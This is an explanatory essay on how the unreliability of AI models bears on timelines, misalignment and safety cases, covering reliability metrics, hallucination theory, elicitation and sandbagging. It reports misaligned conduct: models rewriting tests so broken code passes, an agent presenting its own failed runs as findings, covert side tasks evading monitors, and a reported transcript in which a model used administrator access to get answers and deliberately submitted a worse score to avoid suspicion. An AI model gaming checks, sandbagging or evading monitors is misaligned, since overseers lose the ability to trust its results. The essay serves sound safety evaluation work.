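# What the unreliability of current AI models implies for timelines, misalignment and safety cases

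## What a safety case is and what counts as unreliability

Current AI models are both highly capable and unreliable. They solve problems that specialists had failed to solve, but they also invent facts, give different answers to the same question and get simple steps wrong. Because of these errors, some people expect human-level AI to arrive later than its developers predict. Some see the errors as a sign that models pursue something other than what their developers intended. Others conclude that the models are too error-prone to be dangerous, or that nobody can show that they are safe. All of this matters for the safety case, a document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use.

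Two tasks from November 2026 show how uneven the models' abilities are. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

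The simple task comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published the same week. They gave 18 models 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

To find weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a trial panel had failed, so the scores do not describe everyday use. Human raters working without tools got 90.8% of the seed questions right (the originals from which the researchers made variants), while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of the whole set right on a single try. Models did worst on questions about pictures, where people did best. People did worst on mathematics and language. *An Exam for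 Active Observers* (2026) reports a much wider gap between people and somewhat older models on harder visual puzzles. None of six models could count the loops in any of five tangles, while the three human participants counted all of them correctly.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case combines evidence with step-by-step reasoning to show that people can use a system safely enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a similar way and counts a system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Usually the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. A list of test results is not a safety case, because it lacks an argument for why those results show that the system is safe.

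An invented example shows the parts of a safety case. A company wants to sell access to a model that writes software, and has to consider whether a customer could use the model to attack a water utility.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | The model could not break into a water utility's network, even for a customer who wanted it to |
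| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | Real networks are harder to break into than the company's practice network, so a model that fails on the practice network would fail on a real one |
| Evidence | Facts that a reviewer can check | No successes in 200 attempts on the practice network, some of them after extra training for the task |
| Setting | The conditions under which the argument holds | Access through the company's website for one year, with no new tools and no retraining by customers |

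The terms claim, argument and evidence come from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Buhl and colleagues call the setting the scope. Each part can fail even if the others hold. The count of 200 failures may be accurate and the argument still wrong, if the practice network contains an obstacle that real ones lack. A customer may connect the model to better software after three months, which takes it outside the setting the safety case covers. If the evidence were instead 3 successes in 200 attempts, the model would still be very unreliable, but the company could no longer claim that it "could not" break in. The company would need a different argument, perhaps that an attacker gets too few tries for a success rate of 1.5% to matter.

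The *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has the same structure. It divides the risk of cyberattack into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and then uses practice hacking exercises to stand in for each. It concentrates on the easiest combinations, reasoning that a system that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. That reasoning is less secure for current models than for people, because a technology that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then miscount mugs does not follow the human order of difficulty. Models may follow that order more closely within a single field such as hacking, but a developer has to show that they do.

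"Safe enough" also needs a number or some other standard, and the literature has not settled on one. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a 0.1% risk of catastrophe over the whole period of use as an example of an acceptable risk.

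Safety cases began in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety assurance used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to think through the dangers of their own systems. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases emerged as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they create false assurance because an adequate case is so difficult to write or review.

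### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that could go into an AI safety case into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer contends that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The work starts with a red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker. It lists the ways in which users or the AI system itself might cause disaster and designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after training aimed at them. More has to be true before the failures count for much. The training must be good enough to bring out the ability if the model has it, the model must not acquire the ability during the period of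 use, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with this comparison, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task. (A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.)

A control argument allows that the system might do harm if left to itself, and relies on monitoring and other restrictions to prevent it.

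In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the system could cause a catastrophe but contends that it will not, because it consistently behaves as intended. Tests can support this claim only as far as they resemble real use, and Clymer and colleagues discuss two ways they may fall short. Conditions may change between testing and use, a problem known as distribution shift. For example, users may collectively put far more effort into getting round a model's safeguards than the testers did. Testers may also miss "black swans", very rare inputs that cause the system to misbehave disastrously and that some user will eventually enter.

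In a deference argument, people accept AI advisers' judgement that another AI system is safe. They must first use a separate trustworthiness argument to establish that the advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as systems become more powerful. According to the AI Security Institute, inability arguments weaken as a model's test scores approach the level the developer regards as dangerous, because it then matters more whether the tests capture what the model can really do and whether the danger level is in the right place. The other arguments still include claims of inability. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

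Unreliability therefore strengthens some of these arguments and weakens others. A model that loses track of its task halfway through an attack does less harm, which supports a claim of inability. The same lapses weaken a trustworthiness argument, which requires the model to behave well every time, and the case for relying on the model as an adviser.

### Capability, reliability and propensity

Much of the disagreement about what errors mean comes from running together three properties of a system.

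Capability is what a system can do at its best, given good prompting, tools and enough attempts. The Riemann proof is evidence of capability. It took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). It is little evidence of what Claude would do with a hard problem on one unaided try. Famous results are also a poor guide to success rates. "Successes are announced and failures are not", as the mathematician Terence Tao says in a lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom, who wrote that paper, gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems from a public collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four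 solved none. A larger budget or an expert guide might well raise that figure, so any claim about capability needs to specify how much effort went into the attempt.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is capable of, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Kelly and colleagues measured it by grouping questions into families of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra could answer at least one question in every family, but its chance of answering all four correctly on each of four tries averaged 92.4%.

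Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A model asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might fix the program, or it might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. If it can do both, which one it does depends on its propensity. Similarly, a locksmith may know how to open a neighbour's front door and be able to do it nine times out of ten, but have no inclination to try.

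One failed test does not show which property is at fault, and evaluators use two more terms to discuss this problem. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Clymer and colleagues consider training on worked examples the best current method for an inability argument, because a model that still fails after such training very probably cannot do the task in the way the examples show. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags can produce the same results as one that lacks the ability, so the AI Security Institute wants a safety case to explain how the evaluators guarded against sandbagging.

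### Hallucination, inconsistency and brittleness

"Unreliable" covers several kinds of error, and they have different consequences for a safety argument.

A model hallucinates when it invents something false, such as a court ruling that no court ever gave, and presents it as fact with no sign of doubt. A hallucination can be stable, with the model giving the same false ruling every time anyone asks. People can do something similar. When Kelly and colleagues asked four human raters about an event that never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

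Inconsistency means giving different results on the same input. Models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. An evaluator who asks only once will record whichever answer comes up.

Brittleness is failure after a small change to a problem. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four versions of a spatial puzzle, all with the same logic. Fifteen of the models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three produced only 11 in 324. In a related mistake, a model sometimes gives the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the questioner has changed the crucial detail.

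A wrong answer about the coffee mugs could belong to any of these types. To find out which, an evaluator has to repeat the question several times and then try close variants of it. Few reports of embarrassing errors include either step.

### Four inferences from unreliability

People often infer from this unreliability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, is further away than it looks. The blogger Kruer (2026) makes a similar argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written in September after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the flow of fluids. Kruer argues that models still need laborious supervision on simple tasks and fail when a familiar task changes slightly. Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case for AI because the theorem states exactly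 what counts as success and a computer can check the proof, while most jobs have neither advantage. Kruer disputes the belief that AI can already replace most office workers, or very soon will, and estimating when AGI will arrive from this argument requires further assumptions.

Errors can also be read as evidence of misalignment, which is behaviour directed at something other than what the developer or user intended. Rewriting the tests is much stronger evidence of this than miscounting mugs. The inference to misalignment and the inference to later AGI can both be correct. When AGI arrives depends on how quickly capability and reliability improve, and misalignment depends on what the behaviour is directed at, so a model could be misaligned today and still be many years short of AGI.

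A system that fails often can still succeed occasionally, as in the example of the invented company with 3 successes in 200 attempts. Frequent mistakes therefore don't establish that a system could not carry out something as complicated as a catastrophe. Some people infer that they do, and a developer making an inability argument needs that inference to hold.

The remaining inference is that unreliable systems are hard to prove safe. Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power depend on predictable systems, in which the same input produces the same output and engineers understand how each component behaves. These safety cases also assume that the system stays as reviewers approved it until the next design change. With AI models, however, developers discover many abilities only after training, behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and a supplier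 may update the model without the company that wrote the safety case knowing.

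## How unreliability is measured and how much of it remains

The strength of these inferences depends on how unreliable current models are, and the most common kind of test result does not show that. An evaluator usually runs a model once on each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and reports the share it got right. Two models with the same share can behave very differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database) that each succeed on 80% of their tasks. One makes harmless mistakes, such as putting a file in the wrong folder, while the other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. The share also does not show whether an agent that succeeded at a task would succeed at it again.

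### Every run or at least one run

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. Over k runs:

- the probability that every run succeeds is p^k
- the probability that at least one run succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts (p = 0.9), its chance of succeeding ten times in a row (k = 10) is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.1^10, or almost 100%. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models now win over 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty. A player who wins exactly 90% of games has about a two in three chance of losing at least one of ten games.

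Which figure matters depends on the use. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs every run to succeed, but one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At the 1.5% success rate from the water-utility example, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single job. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will finish a ten-step job correctly only about 35% of the time. This is one reason evaluators measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

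Putting a benchmark average into these formulas can mislead, because an agent's chance of success differs from task to task. Here are two invented agents with the same average, each of which runs every task five times:

| Agent | Average accuracy | Tasks where all five runs succeed | Tasks where at least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
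| Erratic: has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 8% | 99% |

In statistical terms, the steady agent's errors are all bias, and the erratic agent's are mostly variance. Real agents fall between the two. Putting an average success rate into the formulas therefore gives the lowest possible figure for succeeding every time and the highest for succeeding at least once. An evaluator has to run each task repeatedly to find the true figures.

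Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, does this for business tasks and counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of the tasks by that standard and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%. Fable 5's success rate on a single run could be anywhere from 58%, if it behaved like the steady agent, to 90%, if like the erratic one.

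### Twelve metrics for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing mean by reliability. They arrived at four dimensions of reliability and devised twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
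| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much the cost and running time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data arrives in a different format |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the same instruction has different wording |
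| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result, which combines the two metrics above |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

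All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Outcome consistency on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. Over five runs, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The robustness metrics are accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

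The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Even this score can look reassuring, since one of the most accurate agents they tested scored 0.97 despite breaking a rule on 6% of its tasks.

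They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get over 90% of them right. The researchers used 165 of these questions. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with the agent talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

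Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of its data, and asked it afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though both were more accurate.

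On the dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate on 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent therefore scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. So the results are good evidence that reliability has improved less than accuracy, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

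Some of the numbers in circulation are also out of date. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The draft's formula mistakenly scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The researchers corrected the formula, added newer models and closed several loopholes that had let agents find the answers to GAIA questions, in one case by looking them up on websites that host the benchmark. Outcome consistency on the dashboard now ranges from 55% to 87%.

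The study has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what people use agents for, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and a better one might have changed the results. The researchers turned off randomness in word choice where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Five runs per task also give almost no information about a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. The newest model dates from May 2026, so the trend doesn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

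An agent that is right 100% of the time is also perfectly consistent, so rising accuracy could eventually make agents reliable without separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit but consider current agents far from it. In their essay, they estimate that for high-stakes work without supervision, reliability stops mattering somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The p^k formula shows why this threshold is so high. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day gets through a day without a mistake only 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy, compared with 99% of the time at 99.999%.

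Progress might also be faster than it looks. The essay notes that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line. Rabanser and colleagues doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their guess is reasonable, but two years of data on two benchmarks aren't enough to test it.

### Why models state falsehoods

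Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces errors like this to the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Kalai and his co-authors show that a good imitation will contain false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They start with an easier problem, which is to sort statements into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. A base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: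 count a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold, and as false otherwise. If the model cannot sort a certain kind of statement, it must be giving substantial probability to false ones, and it will sometimes produce them. In symbols:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. V is the number of valid statements, and E is the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday, V/E is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

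Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has never seen. It sorts true dates from false ones no better than chance, with an error rate close to one half, so the lower bound on how often it states a wrong date approaches 100%. To estimate how many birthdays fall into this group, Kalai and his co-authors use a method from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

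This result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. The theory also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defined truth only by the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

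Developers use the second stage, post-training, to turn the base model into an assistant, and they could use it to teach the model to admit ignorance. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading models discourages this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest, while another also gets those 60 right but guesses at the other 40 and gets 4 of them right. The guesser scores 64 and ranks higher, although it gave 36 false answers and the other model gave none. A hallucination rate likewise means little without the share of questions the model declined to answer.

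As a remedy, they suggest that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

The bound for base models is proved mathematically, though the proof makes the simplifying assumption that every statement is clearly valid or invalid. The explanation of why hallucinations persist after post-training is an argument about incentives, and a survey of ten benchmarks cannot show how much hallucination would fall if the grading changed.

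Some errors come from faulty reasoning rather than missing facts, and these are simpler to fix. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The company's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and correctly answers one. Better reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. For that, the model needs to look the fact up in a source or answer "I don't know".

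### Performance on real work

Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, unlike much real work. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The graders used a rubric that listed the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that a 65% score on a task is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that the work is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

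In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A mistake like this is harder to catch than a wrong number, because the report reads well and its data are real. A reader would have to check the experiment's set-up to see what went wrong.

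Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

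Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 did a month earlier, which is a large gain if the tasks and the grading were the same in both rounds. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that job.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, also shows low scores and quick improvement. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newer models also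 had better scaffolds, so the models may not account for the whole increase.

Both studies measure the quality of finished work, which is related to reliability but distinct from it. A score of 65% does not show whether the model would miss the same requirements if it tried again. If it would, the model lacks the capability to meet them, and repeated attempts won't help.

### Which failures have shrunk and which persist

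In the Princeton tests, most agents recovered from timeouts, error messages and changes in data format with little or no loss of accuracy. Agents also break fewer rules now. The most capable model from each company had the best compliance score, and most of the remaining violations were minor, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

Simple errors seem to be getting rarer too, at least in text. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that this unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression of one model. The coffee-mug question shows that simple errors with pictures still occur.

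Inconsistency has been harder to reduce. Agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again under identical conditions. They tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can find more ways to approach a problem. Rewording an instruction also still lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where only a few actions make sense at any point, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to run a completely different web search, and that every later step then builds on the mistake.

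Recent models are much better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Such an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and may estimate that rate correctly. But its confidence ratings are almost no help in identifying which tasks it failed, so a person who wants to catch the failures has to check all of its work.

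## Whether an observed failure shows a real limit

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or the evaluators may not have elicited its best performance. The difference matters most for an inability argument, which relies on such failures.

### One success and many failures

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, while one failure proves only that the attempt failed. Repeated failures lower the upper limit on the model's success rate, but slowly. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves a highest possible rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

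| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The hypothetical company whose model failed 200 times on the practice network therefore can't rule out that a persistent attacker would probably get in. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) suggests a stricter standard, in which a developer might show with 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. By the same formula, that takes about 4,600 failures in a row on every task, and realistic tests of manipulation need human participants.

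Evaluators have to check successes too, because a model may have guessed, found a leaked answer or exploited a fault in the grading. Once they have ruled these out, a single success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task.

The table also applies only if future attempts resemble the failed ones. A thousand failures with a bad prompt are weak evidence about what the model would do with a good one, so evaluators have to consider whether something other than a real limit caused the failures.

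### Elicitation and scaffolds

Poor elicitation can hide a model's ability to do a task. The model may refuse because the task looks harmful, misread the instructions, or choose a poor method that a better prompt would have prevented. To check for these problems, evaluators can vary the prompt, test a version of the model that does not refuse, and train the model on worked examples. If the model then succeeds, its earlier failures did not show a real limit.

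Developers have not always managed this. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4's sabotage risks, Anthropic (2025) was not highly confident in its elicitation on any of three tests of covert harmful behaviour, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results. One test measures whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the later Claude Opus 4.6, elicitation on this test was so poor that the company had no confidence in the results.

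Anthropic investigated failures more thoroughly with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it released to selected organisations in April 2026. The model scored low on one of the main tests, SHADE-Arena, in which it has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. Anthropic then searched for prompts that would raise the success rate and tested a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). Neither made the model significantly better at avoiding detection, so refusals and poor prompts are unlikely to explain its low scores.

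The researchers did not train the model on the task itself because they expected that training it directly against the monitor would make it look better at keeping secrets than it is. Elicitation can therefore overestimate an ability as well as underestimate it, at least when the ability is getting past a particular monitor.

A poor scaffold can hide an ability even when the prompt is good. Anthropic found this when it tested Opus 4.6 on kernel optimisation, which means speeding up a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. It treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one.

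The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, well under the threshold. If Anthropic had used only the standard setup, it would have concluded that the model fell short of an expert's working week on this task. The company inferred that current tools, rather than fundamental limits of the model, were limiting some of its capability. The best result so far is 427-fold, and another scaffold might beat it.

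Kernel optimisation may be unusually open to this kind of gain. A computer can time each version of the program, so a scaffold can have the model try many versions and keep the fastest. In work without such a clear score, a scaffold has less information for choosing between attempts. Anthropic also asked 16 of its staff whether better scaffolds and tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so.

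To check whether a poor scaffold caused a failure, evaluators can run the same model with several other scaffolds, including ones built for the task. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. The original ranking had partly measured how well each model performed without a good scaffold.

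### Small budgets and faulty tests

Evaluators usually limit a model's computing time and its number of attempts, and either limit can cause a failure. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview may be able to do every task in the sabotage scenarios the company studied, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. A developer that accepts this has to argue that the model could not do the tasks in secret or without several tries, because it can no longer argue that they are too hard for the model.

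The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

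To check whether the budget caused the failures, evaluators can raise it in stages and record the success rate at each stage. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the failures reflect the budget more than the model's limits. If the rate has levelled off, a larger budget of the same kind will probably not help, though a different scaffold still might.

Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed, as in the Epoch experiment where GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low. Anthropic suspects its tests of secret-keeping are also flawed, because the evaluators write the secret into the prompt, which may make the model more likely to mention it. A model with a hidden goal from training would not have that goal written in its prompt, so it might keep the secret better than the test suggests.

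The simplest way to check for a broken test is to see whether a skilled person or another model can pass it under the same conditions. Evaluators can also read the records of failed runs to see what stopped the model. A low score caused by missing files or a crashed tool is not evidence of a limit in the model.

### Whether a model could be faking

Sandbagging is harder to check for, because the model may also hold back during the check. Anthropic tested an automated auditor on ten older Claude models that had been instructed to behave oddly. The auditor found the odd behaviour in seven without human help. One of the three it missed was passively underperforming on research, which Anthropic says a reviewer could mistake for ordinary weakness.

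Dassanayake and colleagues describe three checks for sandbagging:

- **Change the context.** Evaluators test the same ability in different settings, with more or fewer signs that someone is watching. A sudden improvement when the model seems unobserved suggests that it was holding back.
- **Add noise to the model's parameters**, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse. One that is sandbagging often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability.
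- **Force a dilemma.** Evaluators make the model produce varied answers, so that a consistent pattern of underperformance is hard to keep up. The model then has to perform badly throughout, which makes it less useful, or risk showing what it can do.

Dassanayake and colleagues caution that these methods don't yet give complete assurance. A developer also has to judge how plausible sandbagging is in the first place. Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Opus 4's unreliability was real:

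- Anthropic had worked hard to train the model to perform better and more reliably, and a model would probably find it very difficult to sandbag through that training.
- Unreliability limits how widely the company uses the model and how much access the model gets, so faking it would serve few strategic aims.
- Reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and also able and inclined to hide it.

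A transcript from Mythos Preview tests this reasoning. During an evaluation of its AI research ability, the model had several submissions to choose from, all unfairly good, and it picked one with a worse score so that it would look less suspicious. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model), adds that the model had used administrator access to find the correct answers. It submitted a result with an error of 0.89 when it could have submitted one with an error close to zero.

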